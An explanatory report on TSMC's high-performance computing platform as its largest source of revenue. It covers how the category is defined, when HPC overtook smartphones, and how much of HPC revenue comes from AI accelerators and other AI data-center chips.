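# High-performance computing as TSMC's largest source of revenue, and what it shows about AI demand

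## What TSMC counts as high-performance computing

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, earned 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from a category it calls high-performance computing (HPC). Smartphones, the larger category until 2022, brought in 21%, according to 张's report on the October earnings call, *台积电法说会* (2026).

People often quote the first of these numbers as a measure of demand for artificial intelligence. Whether it can serve as one depends on what TSMC includes in the category. TSMC counts laptops and game consoles as high-performance computing, a term that elsewhere usually means supercomputers and large clusters of servers.

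### What a foundry sells

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips that other companies design. According to its annual report for 2025, TSMC has followed this model since its founding in 1987 and sells no chips under its own name, so it never competes with its customers. Some customers are "fabless" chip companies, such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, which own no factories. Others make whole systems and design chips for their own products. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

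TSMC mainly sells processed wafers, which are silicon discs that each hold many copies of a chip. It also makes masks (the stencils that carry a chip's pattern), joins finished chips into packages, and helps customers with design.

TSMC earns its revenue near the start of the supply chain. A customer designs a chip and orders wafers, and TSMC makes them and bills for them. The chips then have to go through packaging, testing and assembly into a phone or server. So a quarter's revenue reflects orders that TSMC has just filled, mostly for devices that have yet to reach a user.

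That early view can mislead, because foundry revenue reflects what chip buyers thought they would need, and they can be wrong for several quarters at a time. In 2022, TSMC's net revenue rose 43%, from NT$1,587 billion to NT$2,264 billion, according to its annual report for that year. In the same report, TSMC put the fall in shipments at 11% for both smartphones and the main HPC devices. More silicon in each device probably explains part of the gap. But TSMC also described large surplus stocks, which the industry had built up over two years of uncertain supply and began to run down in the second half of 2022.

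For this reason, TSMC tries to gauge demand beyond its direct customers. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company plans capacity with its customers' customers too, mainly cloud providers. A new manufacturing technology now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume, so TSMC has to estimate demand long before the technology brings in revenue.

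### The six platforms

TSMC sorts its revenue by the end use of the chip into six groups, which it calls platforms. The product examples below come from its 2025 annual report. Those for the Internet of Things also come from the 2022 report, which lists health monitors and speakers among the connected devices.

| Platform | Examples | Share of net revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | PC and server processors, AI accelerators, networking chips | 68% |
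| Smartphone | Phone application processors, radio chips, power-management chips | 21% |
| Internet of Things | Chips for smartwatches, smart speakers, health monitors | 4% |
| Automotive | Driver-assistance processors, microcontrollers, in-car networking chips | 4% |
| Digital consumer electronics | Chips for televisions, set-top boxes, digital cameras | 1% |
| Others | Revenue outside the other five platforms | About 2% (the remainder) |

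TSMC says its HPC platform "includes PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers, base stations and more". The annual reports for 2022 and 2025 both use this sentence, so the published definition did not change while HPC's revenue lead over smartphones widened. TSMC's 2025 list of HPC chips includes AI accelerators (chips built mainly to train or run AI models in data centers), PC processors, consumer graphics chips, server processors and high-speed networking chips.

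A processor for a cheap laptop therefore counts as HPC, as do the main chip of a game console, the chip inside a network switch, and a data-center GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI). Chips for tablets and cellular base stations also count, but phone chips do not, even though some tablets and phones use closely related chips. Cryptocurrency mining chips seem to have been included too, since Wei forecast double-digit growth for the platform in 2019 "excluding the cryptocurrency".

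The parts need not move together. For 2026 TSMC projected a decline in PC shipments and growth in the low teens for servers, both inside the one platform. And counting devices gives little idea of the money. Shipments of the main HPC devices grew 9% in 2025, while TSMC's revenue from the platform grew 48%, according to the management report that TSMC issued in January 2026. Revenue growing five times as fast as units fits a shift towards large, expensive data-center chips, though it doesn't prove one. (TSMC gives a separate, approximate figure for AI accelerators.)

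Press reports differ in how clearly they explain the category. TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history* says that it runs from entry-level desktop processors to the largest AI accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 'very nervous' about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter* attributes 58% of 2025 revenue to "AI and HPC processors". That is accurate under TSMC's definition of HPC, but a reader who doesn't know the definition will think of data centers.

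### The change of categories in 2019

TSMC began reporting revenue by platform in April 2019. Before that, it divided revenue among four "applications" (communication, computer, consumer, and industrial/standard). In the *Q1 2019 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2019), Lora Ho, then chief financial officer, presented the new breakdown alongside the old one, which TSMC then dropped. She said the company believed that platforms would "better represent the company's results". The 2025 annual report explains the platforms themselves more fully, saying that customers who had previously asked for a particular manufacturing process had begun to ask for technology suited to a type of product.

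Ho also explained roughly how the old groups map onto the new ones:

- Almost all computer revenue went to HPC.
- About two-thirds of communication revenue went to smartphones and about a fifth to HPC, with a single-digit percentage to each of the other platforms.
- Consumer revenue went mainly to HPC and digital consumer electronics.
- Industrial/standard revenue spread across all six platforms, with about 30% each to smartphones and HPC.

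So the earlier "computer" category doesn't match HPC, because it leaves out the base stations and network equipment counted under communication and the HPC products (presumably mostly consoles) counted under consumer. In that quarter, computer revenue fell 31% from the previous quarter, while HPC revenue fell 26%. Communication revenue fell 27%, while smartphone revenue fell 33%.

A chart that joins the old computer line to the new HPC line will therefore show a jump in 2019 that was not caused by a change in orders. Ho's approximate fractions can be used to convert earlier years, but she gave them with a single quarter's results, so they become less reliable the further back they are applied. The safe starting point for a long comparison is the first quarter of 2019, when smartphones made up 47% of revenue and HPC 29%.

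### Where TSMC publishes the figures

The quarterly management report, a short PDF on TSMC's investor relations site, is the document to open first. It has a table of net revenue by platform for the latest quarter, the previous quarter and the same quarter a year earlier. It also gives each platform's growth rate, total revenue in New Taiwan and US dollars, and the average exchange rate. These figures are enough for the checks below.

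The next source is the transcript of the earnings call, where the chief financial officer reads out the same shares and analysts' questions sometimes bring out why a platform's share changed. TSMC's own copy is the one to use because the company fills in missing material. The July 2026 transcript, for example, contains opening paragraphs on revenue and margins that TSMC added after the call.

The annual report appears only once a year but is the place for definitions, full-year shares and TSMC's account of each end market.

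TSMC's monthly revenue reports come out sooner than any of these, but they don't break revenue down by platform. On September 10, TSMC (2026) reported August 2026 revenue of NT$514.81 billion, up 53.3% from a year earlier, as a single total. Reporters who credit a strong month to AI are inferring the cause from other information.

### Reading the percentages

TSMC calculates platform shares as percentages of net revenue, which covers all its sales. It calculates shares by process node (a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 3-nanometer) as percentages of wafer revenue, which covers only processed wafers. The two tables are close together in the management report and easy to confuse. In 2022, net revenue exceeded wafer revenue by NT$272 billion, or 12% of net revenue. The difference came mainly from packaging and testing, mask making, design services and royalties.

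If sources other than wafers still made up 12% of TSMC's net revenue, the 3-nanometer node's 33% share of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would be about 29% of net revenue. Multiplying 33% by the quarter's total of US$46.72 billion would then overstate 3-nanometer sales by nearly US$2 billion. The current proportion may well differ, so this is only a guide to the size of the error. The difference also matters for AI because most large accelerators need advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and TSMC's income from that work counts towards platform shares but not node shares.

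Journalists sometimes confuse wafer sales with net revenue. A reposted article on 3DTested said HPC made up 57% of "total wafer sales" in the third quarter of 2025, but TSMC's 57% figure is a share of net revenue.

TSMC often reports its headline growth in US dollars, but its platform growth rates are in Taiwan dollars, as the full-year figures for 2025 confirm. Total revenue grew 31.6% in Taiwan dollars and 35.9% in US dollars, and HPC's share rose from 51% to 58%. HPC revenue therefore grew about 50% in Taiwan dollars, or 55% in US dollars. TSMC reported 48%. Because the shares are rounded, growth could have been as low as 47% in Taiwan dollars but no lower than 52% in US dollars, so the reported rate is consistent only with Taiwan dollars.

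The same 3DTested article misses this when it states that dollar sales of HPC chips barely grew in the third quarter of 2025. Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* records HPC revenue as flat on the previous quarter, but that comparison is in Taiwan dollars. Total revenue that quarter rose 6% in Taiwan dollars and 10.1% in US dollars, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). Dividing 1.101 by 1.06 gives a currency effect of just under 4%, so HPC revenue grew by that much in US dollars.

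A year later, exchange rates had the opposite effect. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, reports annual revenue growth for the third quarter of 2026 as 50.9% in Taiwan dollars and 41.2% in US dollars, and attributes the difference to exchange rates. The US dollar figure is usually better for comparing chip spending internationally, because the Taiwan dollar figure partly reflects a weaker Taiwan dollar.

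TSMC rounds each platform's share of revenue to a whole percentage point, so a reported 68% can be anything from 67.5% to just under 68.5%. Rounding hardly affects the size of a large platform's share, but it matters a good deal when comparing one quarter with the next.

The monthly totals for April to June in TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) add up to NT$1,270 billion, and revenue for July to September was NT$1,494 billion, a rise of 17.6%. HPC's share was 66% in the second quarter and 68% in the third. HPC revenue therefore went from about NT$838 billion to about NT$1,016 billion:

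1.176 × 68 ÷ 66 = 1.21, or growth of about 21%.

TSMC reported 22%. Because the published shares are rounded, the calculation can give any result from 19% to 23%, so rounding explains the gap between the two figures. For growth to round to 22%, HPC's true share must have risen by between 2.2 and 2.7 points, slightly more than the published shares suggest.

Calculating growth from revenue shares is unreliable for the small platforms. The Internet of Things went from 5% of revenue to 4% in the same quarter, which would imply that its sales fell by about 6%, but TSMC reported a 5% rise. Where TSMC publishes a growth rate, that figure is better than one calculated from the shares.

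## When HPC passed smartphones, and how far ahead it is now

HPC first overtook smartphones in the first quarter of 2022, when it made up 41% of net revenue and smartphones made up 40%, according to TSMC's *Q1 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022). Three years earlier, smartphones had led by 18 percentage points. By the third quarter of 2026, HPC was 47 points ahead.

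After HPC first passed them, smartphones took back the lead once, in the third quarter of 2022, and drew level at the end of 2023.

### Annual shares

| Year | HPC | Smartphones | HPC's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 44% | −7 |
| 2022 | 41% | 39% | 2 |
| 2023 | 43% | 38% | 5 |
| 2024 | 51% | 34% or 35% | 16 or 17 |
| 2025 | 58% | 29% | 29 |
| 2026, January to September | about 65% | about 23% | about 42 |

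The 2021 shares come from *TSMC Sees Smartphone Revenue Drop, 2-nanometer Production On Track* (Zafar, 2023), and the rest come from TSMC's own figures. Two rows require some arithmetic.

Smartphones' share of TSMC's 2024 revenue can be calculated from the 2025 results. TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports that smartphone revenue grew 11% in 2025 and made up 29% of total revenue, which grew 31.6%. The 2024 share was therefore about 29 × 1.316 ÷ 1.11 = 34.4%, though rounding in the published numbers allows either 34% or 35%.

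For 2026, each quarter's share has to carry the weight of that quarter's revenue. HPC had 61% of $35.9 billion in the first quarter, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), then 66% of $40.2 billion and 68% of $46.7 billion:

(0.61 × 35.9 + 0.66 × 40.2 + 0.68 × 46.7) ÷ 122.8 = 0.65, or about 65%.

A nine-month figure leaves out the fourth quarter, which is usually strong for smartphones, so it slightly overstates HPC's share of revenue compared with full-year figures. In 2025, HPC's share was about 59% for the first nine months and 58% for the full year. Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same period of 2026, the share rose by about 6 percentage points.

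In 2023, HPC's lead over smartphones grew from 2 to 5 percentage points of TSMC's revenue. The gap widened because smartphone revenue fell 8%, while TSMC (2024) reported flat HPC revenue for the year.

### Quarterly shares

| Quarter | HPC | Smartphones | HPC's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 41% | 40% | 1 |
| Q2 2022 | 43% | 38% | 5 |
| Q3 2022 | 39% | 41% | −2 |
| Q4 2022 | 42% | 38% | 4 |
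| Q1 2023 | 44% | 34% | 10 |
| Q2 2023 | 44% | 33% | 11 |
| Q3 2023 | 42% | 39% | 3 |
| Q4 2023 | 43% | 43% | 0 |
| First half of 2024 | about 50% | about 35% | about 15 |
| Q3 2024 | about 51% | about 34% | about 17 |
| Q4 2024 | 53% | 35% | 18 |
| First half of 2025 | about 60% | about 27% | about 33 |
| Q3 2025 | 57% | about 30% | about 27 |
| Q4 2025 | 55% | 32% | 23 |
| Q1 2026 | 61% | 26% | 35 |
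| Q2 2026 | 66% | 22% | 44 |
| Q3 2026 | 68% | 21% | 47 |

Entries marked "about" are calculated from published shares and growth rates. Each of the two half-year rows is the full-year figure minus the third and fourth quarters, and could be off by about 2 points. The figures for the first half of 2023 come from TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2023).

HPC first passed half of TSMC's revenue in 2024, probably in the second quarter. BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q4 FY2024 Earnings Call* reports that HPC made up 53% of fourth-quarter revenue, after growing 19% in a quarter when total revenue grew 14.3%. HPC's third-quarter share was therefore about 51% (53 × 1.143 ÷ 1.19), and above half even allowing for rounding. HPC made up 51% of revenue over the full year, so its share must have averaged close to 50% in the first half. It had started from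 43% at the end of 2023, so if it was still below half in the first quarter, it was probably above half in the second.

### 2022 or 2023?

Some accounts date the crossover to 2023, perhaps partly because TSMC reports its full-year results the following January. For instance, Zafar's January 2023 article on the 2022 results gives smartphones 44% of revenue and HPC 37% for "last year", meaning 2021. A reader who takes "last year" to mean 2022 will date the crossover a year too late.

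One could also reasonably date the crossover to 2023, the first year in which smartphones led in no quarter. HPC's lead in 2022 didn't last. In the third quarter of that year, smartphone revenue rose 25% from the previous quarter while HPC revenue rose only 4%, according to TSMC's *Q3 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022). That put smartphones back ahead, with 41% of revenue to HPC's 39%.

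But even 2023 only just qualifies, because HPC and smartphones each made up 43% of TSMC's reported revenue in the fourth quarter. Smartphone revenue had grown 27% from the previous quarter and HPC revenue 17%, so smartphones may have been very slightly ahead, but the published figures are too rounded to confirm it.

The better date for HPC passing smartphones seems to be 2022, when HPC led in three of the four quarters and over the full year. Rounding can't have created its lead in the first of those three quarters, though the true gap may have been very small.

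### The effect of autumn phone launches

Phone makers launch many of their most expensive models in the autumn and need the chips weeks or months earlier, so TSMC earns more from smartphones in the second half of the year than in the first. Smartphone revenue rose 19% in the third quarter of 2025, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary* (2025), and another 11% in the fourth. It then fell 11% in the first quarter of 2026 and 4% in the second.

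TSMC calls this "smartphone seasonality". The company used it to explain a 5.3% fall in total revenue, in Taiwan dollars, from the previous quarter in the first quarter of 2024, which continued HPC demand partly offset (*Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2024). TSMC (2025) warned of a similar effect in the first quarter of 2025.

Anyone comparing neighboring quarters can easily mistake this pattern for a change in demand for computing. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2023, HPC's lead went from 11 points to nothing, which looks like a collapse. Yet HPC revenue rose 17% in the fourth quarter alone. The same thing happens in reverse each spring, when HPC gains share partly because phone orders have dropped. (HPC's lower share in late 2025 also coincided with the phone season.)

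Comparing the same quarter in different years removes most of the zigzag in the quarterly table. In the third quarters from 2022 to 2026, HPC's share of revenue rose every year, from 39% to 42%, 51%, 57% and 68%. Smartphones' share fell from 41% to 39%, about 34%, about 30% and 21%.

The method isn't perfect, because phone revenue doesn't always peak in the same quarter. It peaked in the third quarter in 2022 and in the fourth in 2023, when TSMC was quickly expanding production on its new 3-nanometer process. Annual shares avoid this problem too, but they take longer to become available.

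HPC gained share in the third quarter of 2026, though it often loses share in that season. Smartphone revenue rose 10% from the previous quarter, as 张 reports, but HPC revenue rose 22%.

### What caused the first crossover

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, eight months after the quarter in which HPC first took the lead, so the boom in chatbots can't have caused HPC to overtake smartphones.

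HPC took the lead because its revenue jumped 26% that quarter. TSMC's smartphone revenue also rose, by 1%, and Wei said that smartphone demand had been better than the company forecast three months before, although Tom's Hardware's *TSMC PC and Server CPU Revenues Topped Smartphones for a Change* (2022) suggests that a lack of recent phone chip announcements was probably part of the reason HPC passed smartphones.

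Counterpoint Research's *TSMC’s Quarterly High-performance Computing Sales Surpass Smartphones for First Time* (2022) is the most detailed outside account from the time. TSMC didn't name its customers, so Counterpoint, a market research firm, inferred who they were. It put Apple first, because of the M-series processors Apple designs for its computers and tablets, and then listed AMD, Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell and Intel. If that is right, the largest customer in the category at the time of the crossover was buying chips for laptops and tablets.

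Counterpoint also had to explain how HPC revenue could grow by nearly 60% in a year when the devices themselves were selling slowly. It expected PC shipments to fall by up to 5% in 2022 and server shipments to rise by only 5% to 8%. Its answer had several parts:

- Cloud companies, mostly American, were building data centers, and Counterpoint expected cloud providers' capital spending to rise 23% in 2022.
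- HPC chips mostly used TSMC's newest processes, from 7 to 4 nanometers, where a wafer costs several times the industry average.
- The chips were getting physically larger, so each one took up more of a wafer, and more of them needed advanced packaging.
- Intel, which had long made its own processors, was starting to send some of the work to TSMC.

Counterpoint already named AI as one purpose of the new data centers, alongside autonomous driving and the "metaverse", and expected demand for AI accelerators to grow by more than 30% a year. But its examples of the main HPC products that quarter also included graphics cards, PC processors and chips for mining cryptocurrency. AI chips became much more important in HPC's later rise.

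TSMC's factories were also full. In TSMC's *Q2 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022), Wei said that demand for phones, PCs and consumer products was softening while data center demand held steady, and that TSMC could move capacity to the stronger areas. This probably helped HPC in the middle of 2022, though smartphones led again in the third quarter. Some of the early growth may also have come from precautionary orders, since Wei had said in April that customers were still ordering to secure supply.

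The crossover was predictable, and in January 2022 SemiWiki (2022) republished a forecast from the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge that HPC would become TSMC's largest business that year. TSMC had just forecast total growth in the high 20s percent, with HPC and automotive growing faster than the company as a whole. The newsletter assumed growth of 15% for smartphones, 50% for automotive, about 28% for the Internet of Things and 10% for the remaining categories. For total growth to reach about 28%, HPC had to grow by 40% or more, which was enough to put it ahead of smartphones.

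The low figure for smartphones was the newsletter's own judgment. TSMC expected its smartphone business to grow at close to the company average, but also said it would grow in line with the number of phones sold. Unit sales had risen about 6% in 2021, and the newsletter doubted they could grow by anywhere near 20%.

The forecast got the order right but the growth rates too low. Zafar gives 2022 growth of 59% for HPC and 28% for smartphones. Part of the difference comes from the exchange rate, because those rates are in Taiwan dollars, which weakened during the year. Counterpoint forecast HPC's share for the year at 42%, only one percentage point too high.

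### From shares to dollars

Smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue has fallen by half since early 2022, but the share alone doesn't show how much smartphone sales changed. Sales for each quarter are the share multiplied by that quarter's total revenue.

| | Q1 2022 | Q3 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $17.6 billion | $46.7 billion | $29.1 billion |
| HPC | $7.2 billion | $31.8 billion | $24.6 billion |
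| Smartphones | $7.0 billion | $9.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Everything else | $3.3 billion | $5.1 billion | $1.8 billion |

Smartphone revenue grew by about 39% over those four and a half years, but it lost share because HPC revenue more than quadrupled. HPC accounted for about 84% of the total increase and smartphones for about 10%.

This comparison overstates the growth in smartphone revenue because it starts in a weak season for phones and ends in a strong one. Between the third quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2026, smartphone revenue rose about 18%, from $8.3 billion to $9.8 billion, and HPC accounted for about 90% of TSMC's revenue growth.

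The gap is even wider over the most recent year. Smartphones brought in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so their revenue in US dollars had stopped growing by the third quarter of 2026. HPC supplied about 95% of the increase in total revenue between those two quarters. Rising component prices may be part of the reason. According to TSMC, Wei said in July 2026 that they were hurting consumer and price-sensitive markets.

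Annual HPC revenue followed a similar pattern, with a pause in 2023. It was about $31 billion in 2022, $30 billion in 2023, $46 billion in 2024 and $71 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it was about $80 billion. TSMC's total revenue for those nine months was $122.8 billion, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

Such conversions are worth checking because published ones can be wrong. The Tom's Hardware article on the crossover put HPC revenue at about $4.3 billion in the fourth quarter of 2021 and $6.8 billion in the first quarter of 2022, which would be growth of 58%, but it also reported growth of 26%.

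Both dollar figures seem to be wrong. HPC's 41% share of $17.6 billion is $7.2 billion, which is also Counterpoint's figure. Growth of 26% would put the previous quarter at about $5.7 billion. Dividing the second dollar figure by the first gives growth of 58% instead. That is close to the nearly 60% that Counterpoint reports over a full year, so the $4.3 billion may be an estimate for early 2021, though that is a guess.

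## How much of the HPC revenue comes from AI chips

The chips that TSMC counts as AI accelerators brought in about $22 billion in 2025, a little under a third of HPC revenue. TSMC gives only a rough percentage, so the true amount could be about a billion dollars higher or lower. Its definition leaves out much of what goes into an AI data center. Under a wider definition, AI probably made up about half of HPC revenue.

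### What TSMC has disclosed

TSMC has never reported AI as a separate platform, but on some earnings calls executives give AI's approximate share of total revenue. They have changed what that figure covers.

| Earnings call | Term | What TSMC counts | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Server AI processors | CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators that train or run AI models | About 6% |
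| April 2024 | Server AI processors | The same, with networking chips and AI in phones and other devices explicitly left out | Low-teens percent (forecast for 2024) |
| October 2024 | Server AI processors | The same | Mid-teens percent (forecast for 2024) |
| January 2025 | AI accelerators | GPUs, custom chips and controllers for high-bandwidth memory, all for AI in data centers | Close to mid-teens percent (2024) |
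| January 2026 | AI accelerators | No new definition | High-teens percent (2025) |

The January 2025 change removed CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most ordinary software. It added controllers for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most large accelerators.

The change in definition probably made little difference at the time. In October 2024 TSMC expected the old category to reach a mid-teens percentage of that year's revenue, and three months later it put the new category at close to mid-teens. Unless the October forecast was badly wrong, the two figures differed by no more than a percentage point or two. The gap may be wider now, because demand for CPUs in AI data centers has since grown.

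### The estimate for 2025

In January 2026, TSMC reported revenue of $122 billion for 2025 and said AI accelerators accounted for a "high-teens percent" of it. If that means 17% to 19%, accelerators brought in $21 billion to $23 billion. HPC brought in 58% of the total, or $71 billion, so accelerators made up 29% to 33% of HPC revenue.

The 2024 figure is vaguer, since "close to mid-teens" could mean anything from 13% to 15%, but an earlier disclosure helps narrow it down. Server AI processors made up about 6% of revenue in 2023, or roughly $4.2 billion, and TSMC said its AI revenue more than tripled in 2024. Three times $4.2 billion is $12.6 billion, or 14% of 2024 revenue.

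The table uses 14% for 2024 and 18% for 2025, with the wider ranges in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $90.1 billion | $122.4 billion | $32.3 billion |
| HPC | $45.9 billion | $71.0 billion | $25.1 billion |
| AI accelerators | $12.6 billion (11.7–13.5) | $22.0 billion (20.8–23.3) | $9.4 billion (7.3–11.6) |
| Rest of HPC | $33.3 billion | $49.0 billion | $15.7 billion |

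Accelerators therefore account for about 37% of HPC's growth in 2025, and for less than half even under the most favorable reading of both percentages. Their share of HPC revenue rose only from about 27% to 31%.

Accelerator revenue grew by about 75% on these figures. In January 2025 TSMC forecast that it would double that year, which is consistent with the figures only at the extreme end of their ranges.

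### What else grew

The rest of HPC grew by about 47% in dollars, which is hard to reconcile with Wei's statement in January 2026 that demand outside AI had bottomed out in 2025 and seen "a mild recovery". TSMC's smartphone revenue grew by about 15% in dollars in 2025. If revenue from PC and ordinary server chips grew at a similar rate, much of the increase in the rest of HPC must have come from other sources.

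Networking chips, which TSMC's accelerator figure excludes, are the most likely source. Large AI models run on many accelerators at once, which need switches and other chips to pass data between them. In January 2026, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan asked about the parts of HPC outside AI. Wei replied that networking chips were "called non-AI" but were in fact related to AI, and that they were still growing very strongly.

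**Server CPUs** are also outside the definition, although every AI server needs some. They have become more important with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and often use ordinary software. In July 2026, TSMC said that agents were causing a "resurgence" of CPUs in AI data centers, adding to demand for accelerators. Wei added that almost all the companies designing these CPUs were TSMC customers, whichever of the main chip architectures they used.

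By October, AI agents' demand for CPUs far exceeded what TSMC could supply, according to the headline of 东方财富网's *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲 AI智能体的CPU需求远超目前供应能力* (2026). On the same call, 张 reports, Wei named networking chips and CPUs for agents as further sources of growth besides accelerators. All this came after 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much CPUs contributed to that year's growth.

**Advanced packaging** could explain several billion dollars of HPC's growth. TSMC put its packaging revenue at about 8% of total revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, or about $7 billion and a little over $12 billion. TSMC doesn't say whether the accelerator figure includes the packaging of those chips. If it doesn't, and all the packaging was for accelerators, the chips and their packaging would explain nearly 60% of HPC's growth. That is an upper limit, since some phone processors also use advanced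 packaging.

PC chips probably contributed too. Work that Intel has moved to TSMC can raise TSMC's revenue even when PC sales are flat. Higher prices and a shift to newer processes would have lifted revenue from every kind of chip. Brett Simpson of Arete Research, another analyst on the January call, estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had risen about 20% in 2025.

### A narrow and a broad estimate

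TSMC publishes no figure for AI revenue in the wider sense, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate. If all HPC revenue outside accelerators was non-AI in 2024, and that non-AI revenue grew 15% in dollars in 2025, as smartphone revenue did, it would have risen from $33.3 billion to $38.3 billion. HPC revenue outside accelerators actually reached $49.0 billion. If the extra $10.7 billion was AI-related, total AI revenue, including accelerators, was about $33 billion.

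This estimate is probably too low, because data centers were already buying networking chips and CPUs for AI in 2024. If a quarter of the rest of HPC revenue was AI-related that year (a guess, since TSMC gives no breakdown), the non-AI part would have been $25.0 billion in 2024 and $28.7 billion in 2025. That would leave about $42 billion for AI in 2025.

| Estimate for 2025 | What it counts | Revenue | Share of total revenue | Share of HPC |
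|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | AI accelerators, as TSMC defines them | $21–23 billion | 17–19% | 29–33% |
| Broad | Accelerators plus other chips bought for AI data centers | about $33–42 billion | 27–35% | 46–60% |
| Upper limit | All of HPC | $71 billion | 58% | 100% |

The broad estimate depends heavily on the assumed 15%. If Intel's orders or higher prices made PC chips grow much faster than phone chips, the estimate is too high. Still, AI data centers almost certainly buy more from TSMC than the narrow figure, and they buy less than the HPC total.

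These figures exclude AI-related chips that TSMC may count outside HPC, such as phone processors with AI features. In July 2026 Wei said AI data centers had caused a shortage of power-management chips, which TSMC makes on much older processes. TSMC hasn't said which platform those chips fall under.

The gap between the narrow and broad figures may have widened in 2026. HPC revenue in the first nine months was about $28 billion higher than a year earlier. Accelerator revenue growth of 57%, roughly the rate in TSMC's long-term forecast, would account for only about a third of that increase. So either accelerators grew much faster than the forecast or much of the growth again came from other chips, and Wei's comments suggest that both happened.

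### Who places the orders

Nvidia is TSMC's best-known customer for AI accelerators. Wei alluded to it in January 2026 when he described the performance gains "from Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin", successive generations of Nvidia's AI chips (two of the names are garbled in the transcript). TSMC also makes AMD's AI accelerators.

The other large group of orders is for custom accelerators. Google designs its TPU with help from Broadcom, a chip company that does similar work for other customers, and Amazon has its own line, Trainium. In July 2026 Wei said TSMC was working with customers to balance its supply of wafers among CPUs, GPUs and "XPUs", an industry term that usually means custom accelerators. He gave no figures for any of them.

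TSMC's annual reports give the revenue share of its largest customers without naming them. In 2024 one customer accounted for 22% of revenue, or about $20 billion, and another for 12%, or about $11 billion. Analysts generally take these to be Apple and Nvidia, respectively. If they are right, Nvidia's purchases were nearly as large as TSMC's total accelerator revenue that year, though some of those purchases were chips for gaming graphics cards and networking.

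Nvidia would have needed to roughly double its spending at TSMC to pass Apple in 2025, assuming that Apple's spending grew in line with smartphone revenue. Accelerator revenue as a whole seems to have grown more slowly than that, but it leaves out some of the chips Nvidia buys, so Nvidia could have passed Apple that year. Nvidia is more likely than not to have passed Apple by 2026, since HPC revenue has continued to grow much faster than smartphone revenue.

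On the July 2026 call, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research raised the risk of depending on so few buyers. He thought TSMC's exposure to its top five customers was becoming larger than ever. Wei said this didn't worry him, because some customers were growing very fast and there were "a lot of new players in the AI industry".

New players don't necessarily make TSMC's revenue more diverse, though. A company that starts designing its own accelerator may order it through Broadcom, and a new AI developer may rent computing from an existing cloud company. In either case, the money reaches TSMC through a customer it already has. Fontanelli pointed out that some of TSMC's direct customers were investing in the companies that buy from them, which ties the buyers more closely together. Wei said TSMC itself did not make such investments.

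### The growth forecasts

TSMC's first forecasts for AI revenue were far too low. In July 2023 it expected server AI processors to grow by close to 50% a year and reach a low-teens percentage of revenue within five years. They reached that share in 2024. In April 2024 TSMC forecast a share of more than 20% by 2028, and by 2025 accelerators alone already made up a high-teens percentage of revenue.

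In January 2025 TSMC forecast that accelerator revenue would grow at a compound annual rate approaching the mid-40s percent from 2024 to 2029. By October 2025 growth was running a little above that, according to VectorShift's summary of the call, and TSMC promised an update in January 2026. In its new forecast, TSMC expected accelerator revenue to grow at a rate approaching the "mid-to-high fifties" percent over the same period, and total revenue to grow at close to 25% a year.

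Small changes in a CAGR make a large difference over five years. Starting from $12.6 billion in 2024:

- At 45% a year, accelerator revenue would reach about $81 billion in 2029.
- At 55% a year, it would reach about $113 billion.
- At 59% a year, it would reach about $128 billion.

If accelerators made up 15% of 2024 revenue instead of 14%, the 2029 figure would be $8 billion to $9 billion higher.

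If total revenue grew 25% a year, it would reach about $275 billion in 2029, and accelerators would make up 41% to 47% of it, up from about 18% in 2025. They would have to supply more than half of TSMC's revenue growth over the five years, compared with about 29% in 2025. Revenue from everything else TSMC makes would double, growing about 15% a year.

Accelerator revenue grew by about 75% in 2025, so it can now grow more slowly, by 50% to 55% a year from 2025 to 2029, and still meet the forecast.

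The forecast for total revenue already looks out of date. In January 2026 TSMC expected revenue to grow by close to 30% that year. It raised this to slightly above 40% in July and to 44% in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Growth of 44% would bring 2026 revenue to about $176 billion, which would then need to grow by only 16% a year to reach $275 billion in 2029. Wei had hinted in January that the 25% forecast might be too low, saying that TSMC "used to be conservative".

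TSMC has not published a new number for accelerators. When Chan asked for one in July 2026, Wei said only that growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger" than before. He said TSMC was withholding a figure because it kept rising. Jeff Su, TSMC's head of investor relations, had restated the question to include whether accelerators now covered the chips used for AI agents, but Wei didn't answer that part.

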